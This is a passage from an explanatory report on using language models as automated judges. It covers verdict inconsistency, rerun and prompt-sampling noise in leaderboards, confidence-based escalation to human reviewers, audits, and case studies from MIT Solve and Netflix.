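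|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 models on both sets. According to the study's abstract, Gemini and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but in the paper's results this is true only of Gemini. The human figures come from 20 graduate students who judged a sample of 50 questions. Different students saw the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between students as well as order effects.

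Most of the second measure comes from verdicts that change when the answers are swapped, rather than from circular preferences. Each pair with conflicting verdicts requires at least one change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, 25% of the 15 pairs conflict, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes. A circle of preferences that all held when the order was reversed would add at least two changes, so at most about one question in six can contain such a circle. GPT-5-Chat needed more changes overall, but even less of its total can come from such circles.

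Many of the conflicts may also do little harm. If two answers are almost equally good, it hardly matters which one the judge picks. The conflicts are a bigger problem when someone uses the individual verdicts, for example to train another model.

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from pair to pair. When a judge first wrote a rubric for each question and applied it to all 15 pairs, the number of conflicting pairs fell by 16%. They also compared pairwise verdicts with the same judge's scores for single answers. For GPT-5-Chat, the two agreed in 78% of cases on the easy set but only 42% on the hard set. When answers are close, which one is ranked best can therefore depend on whether the judge scores or compares them.

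### Rerunning the same judgements

A second run gives different verdicts even with the same answers, prompt and judge. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare answers by GPT-4.1 mini with those of a baseline, o3-mini, on the 500 coding and maths prompts in the second version of Arena-Hard. Yorke fixed the judge's version and set its temperature to zero, which should make the output as repeatable as possible. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the average of the two verdicts decided whether a prompt was a win, a tie or a loss.

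Three identical runs comparing GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, where 50 means the two systems are equally good. But between one run and another, an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed between win, tie and loss. The overall score stayed stable because the changes went both ways. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini.

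Most changes affected close cases. The outcome changed for 43% of prompts that a separate run had scored as an exact tie, but for only about 5% of those where that run had shown a strong preference.

New instructions can change many verdicts while barely changing the overall score. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, the score fell by only 0.5 points, but 26.9% of outcomes changed, 6.7 percentage points more than expected from reruns alone. Telling the judge to give its verdict without any reasoning, while also dropping several other instructions, had a larger effect. Ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts and the score fell by 4.1 points, although only 4% of prompts switched from one winner to the other.

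A one-point change makes little difference when two systems are far apart, but it matters more on a crowded leaderboard. When scored with Arena-Hard's own method and ranked against its published results for 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 in the three identical runs.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran a similar test with ten systems. Four judges each assessed the same answers ten times, again at temperature zero. Three judges completed all the benchmarks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not finish AlpacaEval 2. On the original Arena-Hard, pairs of runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of verdicts on average. The rate was 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The true rates may be higher, because the cloud platform may sometimes have returned stored verdicts instead of new ones.

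These rates are lower than Yorke's, but the two experiments measured different things. Yorke combined two verdicts per prompt, either of which could change the outcome, and compared two systems that were almost equally good. Ayyagari counted single verdicts and used an early version of GPT-4 as the baseline, which probably made more comparisons one-sided.

### Noise from the choice of prompts

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of what users might ask, and another sample could favour a different system. To measure how much this adds to the judge's own randomness, Ayyagari recalculated the ranking 20,000 times. Each repetition drew as many prompts from the benchmark as it contains, at random and with repeats allowed, and used one of the ten runs for each prompt. If the higher of two neighbouring systems stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the repetitions, Ayyagari called their positions indistinguishable.

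A ranking of ten systems has nine pairs of neighbours. The table shows how many of these pairs were indistinguishable with both sources of noise and with each source alone.

| Benchmark | Judge | Both | Prompts only | Judge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Arena-Hard | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
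| AlpacaEval 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Between two and seven of the nine positions were therefore uncertain, mostly because the number of prompts was limited. The judge's randomness alone could make the order of up to four pairs uncertain, but these were largely the same close pairs that the choice of prompts already made uncertain, and it added at most one more. Rerunning the judge therefore can't replace adding prompts, because even a perfectly repeatable judge would leave almost as many positions uncertain. Halving the uncertainty due to the choice of prompts takes about four times as many prompts. The counts also depend on the ten systems, since systems that differed more in quality would have fewer uncertain positions.

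Switching to another judge changed the order of the systems more than rerunning the same one. On Arena-Hard, two runs of the same judge reversed on average about two or fewer of the 45 pairs formed by the ten systems, while two different judges reversed about 3 to 13. Some of this disagreement between judges may come from a length limit that cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where answers were rarely cut off, different judges reversed only about one to three pairs.

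Ayyagari also chose 15 pairs of systems with an expected winner, for example because a company sells one as its more capable model. With Gemini as the judge, the expected winner stayed ahead in all ten runs for 12 of the 15 pairs. It stayed ahead in every run of every judge for only 8 pairs. In one of the other pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Qwen3 235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. This could be a preference for its own answers or another effect of the incomplete answers.

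### Tied ranks and the top k

Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times and giving neighbouring systems the same rank when a statistical test can't distinguish them. The test should use the difference between the two systems' scores on each prompt. Checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap would produce too many ties, because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores and so affects the difference less than it affects either score.

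A test may fail to separate the first system from the second and the second from the third, yet show that the first is clearly better than the third. Giving all three the same rank would hide that difference. A leaderboard can instead publish a range of ranks for each system, such as "1st to 2nd" or "2nd to 4th".

Picking the top *k* items also sets a cutoff, between places *k* and *k* + 1. In Ayyagari's experiment, Claude Haiku almost never changed a verdict, yet its top five on Arena-Hard differed in at least 36% of the comparisons between two runs. The systems in fifth and sixth place were so close that a few changed verdicts were enough to swap them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three changed in at least 51% of comparisons, while Gemini's top one, three and five never changed.

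A funder who accepts the best 30 of 100 proposals faces the same difficulty if the 30th and 31st are nearly equal. One solution is to draw lots among the proposals that the scores can't separate.

### Why weak judges can still rank well

A judge can make many mistakes on individual answers and still put systems in the right order. Thakur and colleagues showed this in 2024 with nine systems that answered 400 trivia questions. Mistral 7B, a small model, agreed only moderately with people about individual answers, scoring 66 out of 100 on a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. A simple program that checked whether the answer contained the reference text scored 64. But the two judges' rankings of the nine systems had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ranking, about as high as that of GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger judge.

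The researchers compare such a judge to a strict teacher who gives everyone low marks. The text-matching program rejects correct answers that use different words, but if it does this about equally often for every system, the ranking stays the same. However, the task favoured weak judges because the answers were short, each question had a reference answer, and the nine systems ranged from small Llama 2 models to GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the judges had more trouble telling the weaker systems apart.

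Zhang and colleagues report stable rankings on a larger scale. They built a bank of about 220,000 questions from Chinese university exams, gave each system a random sample, and had GPT-4o mark the answers from 0 to 3. The order of the systems they retested was the same in three samples of 1,000 questions, one of 2,000 and one of 4,000. In another test, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro marked the same 1,300 answers. The correlations between their rankings were at least 0.847, even though Gemini and Doubao agreed much less with human experts on individual answers (average kappas between 0.40 and 0.49) than GPT-4o did (about 0.90).

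The repeated samples tested whether the choice of questions affects the ranking under one judge, not whether that judge gives the same marks twice. Some positions on the full leaderboard are also less secure than others. DeepSeek-V3's score had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across samples, but it led Qwen 3 235B by only 0.05 points.

These results are compatible with the unstable rankings described above. Even a poor judge can easily order systems that differ widely in quality, provided its errors affect them about equally. When systems are close in quality, a small bias towards one of them or a different set of prompts can reverse the order.

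### When a ranking is enough

A ranking is enough when the number of items to accept is already fixed. A team that will continue work on exactly one of three prototypes only needs to know which is best, and an editor with time to read ten submissions only needs to know the top ten. If accepting none of the items is an option, a ranking is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the best one is good enough.

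Relative scores don't show how good a system is in absolute terms. Zhang and colleagues divide each system's score by the leader's and multiply by 100, so the leader gets 100 whether it earned 94% of the available points, as in their study, or only 40%. Bradley–Terry strengths also wouldn't change if every system got worse but each one's chances of beating the others stayed the same.

Suppose the company in the running example compares its chatbot, 70% of whose answers are acceptable, with two others that reach 60% and 50%. Its chatbot is the best of the three but falls short of the 75% the company requires for release, so the company should release none of them. The company needs a labelled sample and a corrected pass rate to find out that even the best chatbot falls short.

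Picking the best of several answers to one question has the same problem. Suppose a chatbot writes four answers to each of 100 questions, and for ten questions all four are unacceptable. Even if the judge ranks perfectly, the company would send customers ten bad answers. It could instead send the winning answer only if it reaches a cutoff. With a pairwise judge, experts could provide an example of a just-acceptable answer to each question, which the winning answer would also have to beat. The example replaces a numerical cutoff, but the company still has to decide how good an answer must be.

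## Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers

Moving the cutoff can't reduce false accepts and false rejects at the same time. To reduce both, the company can have people decide some cases, but it then needs a rule for choosing which ones.

### Accept, reject or review

The simplest rule uses two cutoffs. The company accepts answers that score 9 or 10, rejects those that score 5 or below, and sends the rest to a reviewer. This rule settles 450 of the 1,000 answers automatically, so coverage is 45%, and reviewers read the other 550. The 450 automatic decisions include 20 false accepts and 30 false rejects. If the reviewers always reach the experts' verdict, these 50 errors are the only ones left.

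The company therefore pays for 550 reviews to avoid 150 of the 200 errors it would make with a single cutoff of 7. Some of those reviews are much more useful than others. The table shows how many errors 100 reviews would avoid at each score, compared with the best automatic decision for that score. The last column counts each false accept as three errors.

| Judge's score | Answers | Errors avoided per 100 reviews | The same, if a false accept counts as three |
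|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 320 | 6 | 19 |
| 8 | 240 | 17 | 50 |
| 7 | 180 | 33 | 67 |
| 6 | 130 | 38 | 38 |
| 5 or below | 130 | 23 | 23 |

A review band from 6 to 8 is a poor choice if false accepts and false rejects are equally bad, because reviewing the lowest scores avoids more errors than reviewing the 8s. The band makes sense if a false accept is three times as bad as a false reject and 100 reviews cost the company more than 23 false rejects but less than 38. These conditions come from the cost rule for cutoffs, with the cost of a review added.

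Real reviewers also make mistakes, and they get the answers people are most likely to disagree on. If they got 10% of the 550 wrong, that would add 55 errors and more than double the total.

### Middling scores and low confidence

A judge may consistently give an answer a middling score because the answer is mediocre, but the rule above treats such a score as a sign that the judge may be wrong. Suppose the judge scores one answer 6 in all ten runs, and gives another a 9 in six runs and a 3 in four. The first answer is probably borderline, and a reviewer has to decide how good is good enough. The second may be very good or very bad depending, for example, on whether a figure in it is correct, which a reviewer has to look up. If the company ran the judge only once, it would most likely get a 9 for the second answer and accept it without review.

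Escalation should depend on the chance that people would disagree with the decision. The running example gives this chance only for groups of answers. The experts agree with 94% of acceptances at a score of 9 or 10 and with 77% of rejections at 5 or below. If the judge could estimate the chance for each answer separately, the company could avoid the same number of errors with fewer reviews. Repeating the judgement isn't enough to estimate it, because a judge can make the same mistake every time, as Norman and colleagues found with the order of answers.

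### Setting a confidence threshold

Much of the later work on escalation builds on *Trust or Escalate* by Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024). The user picks a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the method finds a confidence threshold to meet it. The judge's verdict stands only when its confidence reaches that threshold. The judges in the paper pick the better of two answers, but the same steps work for pass-or-fail verdicts.

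The method first needs a measure of the judge's confidence. Asking the judge to rate its own confidence works badly, and so does using the probability that the model assigns to its verdict. Jung and colleagues instead simulate annotators. They show the judge five example verdicts by one human annotator, ask it to predict that annotator's verdict on a new pair, and repeat this for five annotators. If the predicted probabilities that each annotator prefers answer A are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the verdict is A, with a confidence equal to their average, 0.74.

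On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the average gap between confidence and actual agreement was about 22 percentage points for both of the simpler measures and 9.5 points for simulated annotators. When the researchers replaced the example verdicts with random ones, the gap for simulated annotators rose only to 11.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on real people's preferences, and may have come from averaging over several prompts.

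Next, the method needs a labelled sample, usually of 500 pairs in these experiments. For each possible threshold, the researchers count the labelled pairs on which the judge's confidence reaches it, and how many of these verdicts disagree with the human majority. Because the observed rate of disagreement could be low by luck, they calculate an upper bound:

upper bound = the highest true rate *R* at which *k* or fewer disagreements in *n* pairs would still have a probability of at least δ

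Here δ is the accepted risk of setting the threshold too low. If δ is 10% and the judge disagrees with people on 5 of 100 pairs, the upper bound on its disagreement rate is 9.1%. A judge with a true disagreement rate of 9.1% would produce 5 or fewer disagreements in one of ten such samples. With 6 disagreements, the bound would be 10.3%, which is too high for a target of 90% agreement.

The search starts with the strictest threshold and tries lower ones until the bound exceeds the permitted rate. This invented sample shows the search with a permitted rate of 10%.

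| Confidence threshold | Labelled pairs at or above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.85 | 160 | 11 | 6.9% | 10.2% |

The search stops at 0.85 and the company uses 0.90, although the observed rate of 6.9% at 0.85 looks good enough. Someone who tried every threshold and kept the passing one with the highest coverage would sometimes pick one that had passed by luck. Testing the thresholds in order and stopping at the first failure prevents this without a correction for the number of thresholds.

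Finally, Jung and colleagues combine several judges in a cascade. A cheap judge evaluates every pair first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and so on. They set each threshold using only the labelled pairs that earlier judges left undecided. They also divide δ among the judges, so with three judges and an overall risk of 10%, each threshold has a risk of 3.3%. If every judge meets the target on the cases it decides, the cascade as a whole does too.

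### The summarisation test and the guarantee

In one test, Jung and colleagues ran a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of summaries that several people had compared. The target was 90% agreement with the human majority. They repeated the test 1,000 times, each time splitting the data at random into a labelled sample and a test set.

| Method | Coverage | Runs with at least 90% agreement |
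|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides if its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, with a threshold based on the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, with thresholds based on the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

A threshold based on the observed rate gave about the same coverage as the full method but missed the target in more than half of the runs. The two weaker judges made 56.5% of the cascade's decisions, which saves money. But the cascade left 44.3% of the pairs undecided, and a company that needed a verdict on every pair would have to send the rest to human reviewers.

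The guarantee's two percentages are easy to confuse. With a target of 90% and a δ of 10%, there is at least a 90% chance that the thresholds are high enough for the judges to agree with the human majority on at least 90% of the new cases they decide. Up to one labelled sample in ten may therefore yield thresholds that are too low, and a company can't tell from its sample whether this has happened.

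The guarantee applies to average agreement across all the cases the judges decide. If the judges agreed with people on 95% of 900 simple questions but only 50% of 100 questions about refunds, overall agreement would be 90.5%, which would meet a 90% target. A company that cares about refunds needs a separate labelled sample and threshold for those questions.

The guarantee also assumes that the labelled cases and the new cases are independent random draws from the same population. An update to the chatbot or a new group of customers can break this assumption. When the chatbot in the running example got worse, only 87% of the answers scoring 9 or 10 were acceptable, so accepting them automatically would no longer meet a target of 90%.

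Jung and colleagues tested one such change by taking the labelled sample and the test set from conversations with different chatbots. The method still met each target in more than 90% of runs. But for a target of 85% agreement, coverage was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% when both sets came from the same chatbots. All the conversations came from the same collection, so the change was mild, and the test doesn't show how well the method would work with new topics or a new version of the judge.

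The researchers also checked whether the judges declined the cases that people find hard. Three to five people compared each of 600 pairs. On average, 90% sided with the majority on pairs the judges decided and 82% on pairs the judges declined. This suggests that the confidence measure works as intended. It also means reviewers get the more disputed cases, where a single reviewer's verdict is less reliable than usual.

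### Searching for evidence before asking a person

Some cases are uncertain only because the judge lacks a fact. For these, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a web search before human review. The judge decides whether a chatbot answered a factual question correctly. If its uncertainty is too high, the system adds search results to the prompt and runs the judge again. If the uncertainty is still too high, the judge abstains and the system marks the case for a person. With a permitted error rate of 20%, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 decided nearly half of the cases in one trivia benchmark without a search. A search won't help if the uncertainty is about standards, such as whether a curt but correct reply is acceptable.

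This system has one threshold for the judge's first verdict and another for its verdict after the search. The researchers use the same kind of upper bound as Jung and colleagues and prove that it holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance. But their main procedure tries many pairs and keeps the one with the highest coverage, so a pair can again pass by luck. They also report a cautious version that divides δ by the number of pairs tried.

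This division makes the test much stricter. Showing with 95% confidence that errors are below 20% takes at least 14 labelled verdicts, all correct, for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. With 100 candidates for each threshold, and so 10,000 pairs, the minimum rises to 55. The labels in these experiments came from automatic comparison with reference answers, including by another LLM, so the results show agreement with those labels rather than with people. Badshah and colleagues did not carry out the human review.

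### A cheap judge backed by a strong one

Escalation can also save money by reserving an expensive judge for difficult cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. JEV cost about $0.04 per 1,000 judgements, compared with $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Cases went to GPT-6 Astra when JEV's highest probability was below 0.9.

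The researchers set this threshold using 96 labelled pairs and then tested it on 1,610 others. The cascade was right on 93.4% of them, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. It escalated 25% of the pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of fairly ordinary comparisons, and 65% of those from JudgeBench, which has difficult problems in subjects such as maths and coding. In a later live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, the cascade and GPT-6 were equally accurate, but the cascade escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

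The right threshold also depended on the task. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, the cascade had to escalate 90% of cases on JudgeBench but none on RewardBench. Li and colleagues therefore advise setting the threshold on about 100 labelled cases from the task at hand. Like Jung and colleagues, they recommend using a cautious bound instead of the observed result. In their simulations, using the bound reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

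No confidence threshold helps if a judge's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. Li and colleagues found that the two were unrelated when judges had to decide, without a source to check against, whether a general chatbot response contained made-up claims. People had labelled half of the 200 responses as containing such claims, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Agreement with the labels | Average confidence |
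|---|---|---|
| JEV | 53.5% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.0% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 96% |

JEV's confidence had an AUC of 0.498, so it was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. A company that accepted only confident verdicts would have automated most of the task and been wrong almost half the time. Some labels may be wrong, since the researchers found many faulty ones in another part of the same benchmark. Even so, a company with such labels would have no evidence that the judge can do the task.

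### Errors that judges share

A cascade corrects an error only if the first judge has low confidence in its verdict and the next judge gets the case right. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested how often different judges make the same mistakes. They used 5,003 human-labelled judgements, each on one criterion, to compare JEV and Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, with three inexpensive LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

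On seven datasets with graded scales, the researchers selected JEV's 12 most confident errors per dataset, 84 in all. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 (96%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 50% would have done so. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 95% of JEV's confident errors.

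Some of these may not be clear errors, because the judges may have given a defensible minority view when human raters disagreed. Of JEV's 84 cases, 72 came from data with several human raters per item, and the raters had disagreed in 62 of those. But the judges also repeated errors when the raters were unanimous.

As a result, cascades added little accuracy. No cascade that started with JEV and was backed by the inexpensive LLM judges beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen on the test data, which inflates the measured gains. But on most of the nine datasets, a cascade could match the best LLM judge for less than half the cost.

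JEV and GPT-6 shared fewer errors on difficult problems with checkable answers. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was also wrong in only 15 of the 75 cases that JEV got wrong, which is why escalation helped so much there. But across the three main benchmarks, JEV gave its verdict a probability of 1 in 2,332 cases, and the two judges were both right or both wrong in all but two of them. About 50 of these verdicts disagreed with the labels, and asking GPT-6 would have corrected almost none.

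### Random audits

The rule sends reviewers only the cases with low confidence, so they never see the judge's confident errors. In the running example, the reviewers could judge all 550 answers correctly without seeing any of the 20 bad answers that scored 9 or 10. The problem could also grow without anyone noticing. If the chatbot started to write bad answers that score 9 instead of 7, fewer answers would go to review, and the company might think quality had improved.

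People can check for bad answers among those accepted automatically by auditing a random sample, preferably without seeing the judge's scores. Of the 320 automatically accepted answers, 6% are bad, so an audit of 50 would find about three bad ones on average and would have only a 3% chance of finding none. Showing that errors are very rare requires a larger audit. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are bad, auditors would have to read 59 without finding a bad one. To show that fewer than 1% are bad with the same confidence, they would have to read 299 without finding one.

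The company should also audit rejected answers. In the example, experts would have accepted 23% of the answers that scored 5 or below, so even an audit of 20 would probably reveal the problem.

Measuring the judge's error rate on the cases it decided alone requires a separate audit. Ordinary review covers the cases on which the judge is least reliable, so its error rate there shows little about the rest. Auditors can sample risky topics more heavily if they record each answer's chance of being selected and weight the results accordingly.

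### MIT Solve's three-way screen

MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a three-way rule in practice. MIT Solve runs annual competitions for projects with a social purpose. With researchers from Harvard Business School and the University of Washington, it built a tool that estimates the probability that an application will pass the first screening. The tool marks each application "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review", and a staff member decides those marked "To Review".

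Staff rejected most of the applications they reviewed, with some variation between categories.

| Category | Reviewed applications that staff rejected |
|---|---|
| Health | 73% |
| Learning | 72% |
| Climate | 65% |
| Economic Prosperity | 59% |

MIT Solve had been cautious about automatic rejections and concludes that it could now adjust its thresholds to save more staff time. The averages alone don't justify this. Rejecting every application in the review band would have eliminated the 27% to 41% that staff advanced. Whether to adjust the thresholds depends on how many applications staff advanced from the lower end of the band. They probably advanced fewer there, because the applications they advanced had higher passing probabilities on average. MIT Solve could check this by calculating the share that staff advanced at each probability level.

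A few more wrong rejections might do little harm, since only 3% of the reviewed applications reached the semifinals and under 1% became finalists or winners. But the staff's decisions are an independent check on the tool only if the staff didn't see its passing probabilities. A later section covers a field experiment on how AI advice affects MIT Solve's screeners.

MIT Solve also audited 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed without review. People agreed with the tool on 70 of them, or 87.5%. If the sample was random, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 22%. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that people failed, and in the other two it had done the reverse. When staff looked at those two again, they decided that the tool had been right about one. The other was a false reject, although reviewers thought it would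 not have reached the semifinals.

MIT Solve considers this split reassuring because a weak application that passes can still fail in a later round, while one that fails is out. That is a good reason to prefer false accepts here, but the split doesn't show that false rejects are rare, because MIT Solve doesn't report how many of the 80 applications the tool failed. Two false rejects would be 5% of 40 failed applications but 20% of 10. Re-examining only the disagreements can also make the tool look better than it is, because this can correct human mistakes that counted against the tool but can't uncover cases where the tool and the human were both wrong.

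The tool's reasons were worse than its decisions. In 53% of cases where the tool and people both failed an application, people thought at least one of the tool's selected reasons was wrong. They considered 63% of its written explanations good enough to send to applicants, and MIT Solve decided not to use the explanations for feedback yet.

### Netflix's judge and its weekly check

Netflix uses an automated judge without human review of individual cases. The judge checks short texts that explain why a film or series resembles something the viewer has watched (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*).

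During tests with Netflix members, a model wrote hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week, and the judge checked each one against three mandatory criteria. If an explanation failed, the system sent the judge's reason back to the model, which could try again up to three times. If the last attempt failed, Netflix showed no explanation. More than 75% passed within this limit. Dropping the rest makes sense because a missing explanation does little harm, while a bad one may damage viewers' trust. An essay or a grant application is different, because someone loses out if the judge is wrong.

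Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad draft will pass, even if the drafts don't improve. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 10% of bad drafts, and the model writes four bad drafts in a row. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the four passes.

People check for this kind of problem every week. They assess about 300 explanations drawn from those that passed at once, those that passed after a revision and those that Netflix dropped, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct. Kong and colleagues then compare the judge and each rater with this majority. For each measure, such as specificity, the judge has to meet this condition:

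judge's result ≥ raters' average − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' results

The limit adapts to how hard the sample is, because raters usually differ more on difficult cases. With only three raters, it can also move a lot for other reasons. If their specificities are 0.87, 0.85 and 0.83, the judge needs a specificity of at least 0.81. With 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, which have the same average, it needs only 0.65. Badly trained raters could therefore make a poor judge look acceptable, so Netflix would do well to set a fixed minimum too.

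The judge stayed within the limit on every measure throughout Netflix's five-week test with tens of millions of members. If it had gone outside the limit, Netflix would have revised the judge's rubric, and a person would have had to approve the new version. Because this never happened, the test doesn't show how well the process works.

The weekly reading was still useful because people noticed problems the measures had missed. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that had similar labels but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every mandatory criterion but were still confusing. When a problem kept recurring, Netflix's experts rewrote the raters' guidelines and adjusted the judges to match. Comparing the judges' verdicts with the raters' would not have revealed these problems, because both followed the same incomplete guidelines.

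## Several scores per item: combining them or showing them separately

Netflix's judge checks each explanation against three mandatory criteria, and one failure is enough to reject it. A company could instead merge the scores on all dimensions into a composite score, or show a reviewer the separate scores side by side as a score profile.

### How the rule decides the winner

Suppose a judge scores three drafts of the same customer-service reply from 1 to 10 on accuracy, safety and helpfulness. The highest value under each rule is in bold.

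| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Safety | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Helpfulness | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Average with equal weights | **7.33** | 7.00 | 6.67 |
| Lowest score | 4 | **7** | 5 |
| Average with half the weight on safety | 6.50 | 7.00 | **7.25** |

A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, with weights that sum to 1. A high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another, and the weights determine how many points that takes. With equal weights, one extra point of helpfulness offsets one lost point of safety. If safety has half the weight and the other two dimensions have a quarter each, offsetting that lost point takes two extra points of helpfulness.

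Draft A wins when safety has less than 40% of the weight, and C wins when it has more than about 43%, if accuracy and helpfulness split the rest equally. B, the only draft without a weak point, wins only in the narrow range between. A company that wants balanced answers is therefore better off setting a minimum for each dimension than searching for the right weights.

A minimum of 5 on every dimension would eliminate A. The company could then compare the averages of B and C, and with equal weights it would choose B. An automatic failure rule applies the same idea to a single dimension or a specific fault, such as revealing another customer's address, so that an answer fails regardless of how well it does otherwise.

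One item dominates another if it is better on at least one dimension and no worse on any. None of the three drafts dominates another. But B would dominate a fourth draft with scores of 6, 6 and 7, so the company could discard that draft without agreeing on weights. Dominance settles few choices when there are many dimensions. If the dimensions were unrelated and there were no ties, one of two items would dominate the other in 1 in 4 cases with three dimensions and 1 in 256 with nine.

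### Random errors under each rule

Random errors partly cancel out in an average, but they push the lowest score down. Suppose an item deserves a 7 on each of three dimensions, and the judge independently gives it a 6, 7 or 8 on each with equal probability. Its average is still 7 in the long run, but its lowest score is a 6 in 70% of cases. Ranking by the lowest score therefore underrates items that are equally good on every dimension.

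Minimums also produce more false rejects as the number of dimensions grows. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of good answers on each dimension, and these errors are independent, 14% of answers that are good on all three dimensions fail at least one minimum. With nine dimensions, 37% do. The Florida school district that replaced one cutoff with several had a similar problem, because few pupils met every condition. Someone also has to justify each minimum, as with the journal pre-screen that requires both an overall mean and a minimum on each criterion.

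### Reasons to show the profile

A composite score requires people to agree on weights before they see the cases and to apply the same weights to every case. A reply about a medicine may call for different trade-offs than one about a lost parcel. A reviewer who sees the separate scores can decide case by case how much a low safety score matters.

The profile also keeps a serious fault visible. An answer with scores of 8, 7 and 7 has the same average as A, so a reviewer who sees only 7.33 can't tell which of the two has the safety problem.

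A judge may be reliable on some dimensions and unreliable on others. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, found that they can approximate clinicians' ratings when the task concerns observable properties. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, which evaluated a judge of answers to surgical patients' questions, cautions that judges may be less reliable on subjective, contextual or safety-sensitive matters. A reviewer who knows a judge's weak dimensions can trust those scores less.

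*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) shows how uneven a judge can be. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and trained annotators scored 242 customer-service conversations with voice agents (AI systems that customers speak to) on the same metrics. For each metric, the researchers divided the average human score by the judge's average, so a ratio of 1 means the two averages are equal. The ranges below cover both judges and three set-ups that differed in what the agent knew about the customer.

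| Metric | Human score ÷ judge's score, telecom | Human score ÷ judge's score, retail |
|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency | 0.83–0.97 | 0.76–0.90 |
| Confirmation recall | 1.0–1.1 | 0.73–0.96 |
| Irreversible action safety | 4.0–6.1 | 1.2–1.8 |
| Safety recall | 3.1–5.6 | 1.1–1.6 |
| Reaching the goal despite speech-recognition errors | 0.12–0.27 | 0.38–0.66 |
| Error rate | 0.86–2.7 | 2.9–6.0 |

The judges' efficiency scores were close to the human scores, but their safety scores in telecom were far lower. In one set-up, the human average for irreversible action safety was 0.98, while the GPT-4.1 judge's was about 0.18. With a minimum score of 0.5, the agent would have passed on the human scores and failed on the judge's. All three human annotators gave high safety scores, so the gap isn't due to one unusually generous annotator.

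Singh and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that the safety metrics have the largest gaps. In telecom, the judges' scores for reaching the goal were roughly four to nine times the human scores, a gap at least as large as the one for safety but in the opposite direction. In retail, the gap was larger for error rate than for safety. The ratios also compare only averages, so a ratio near 1 doesn't show that a judge was right about individual conversations.

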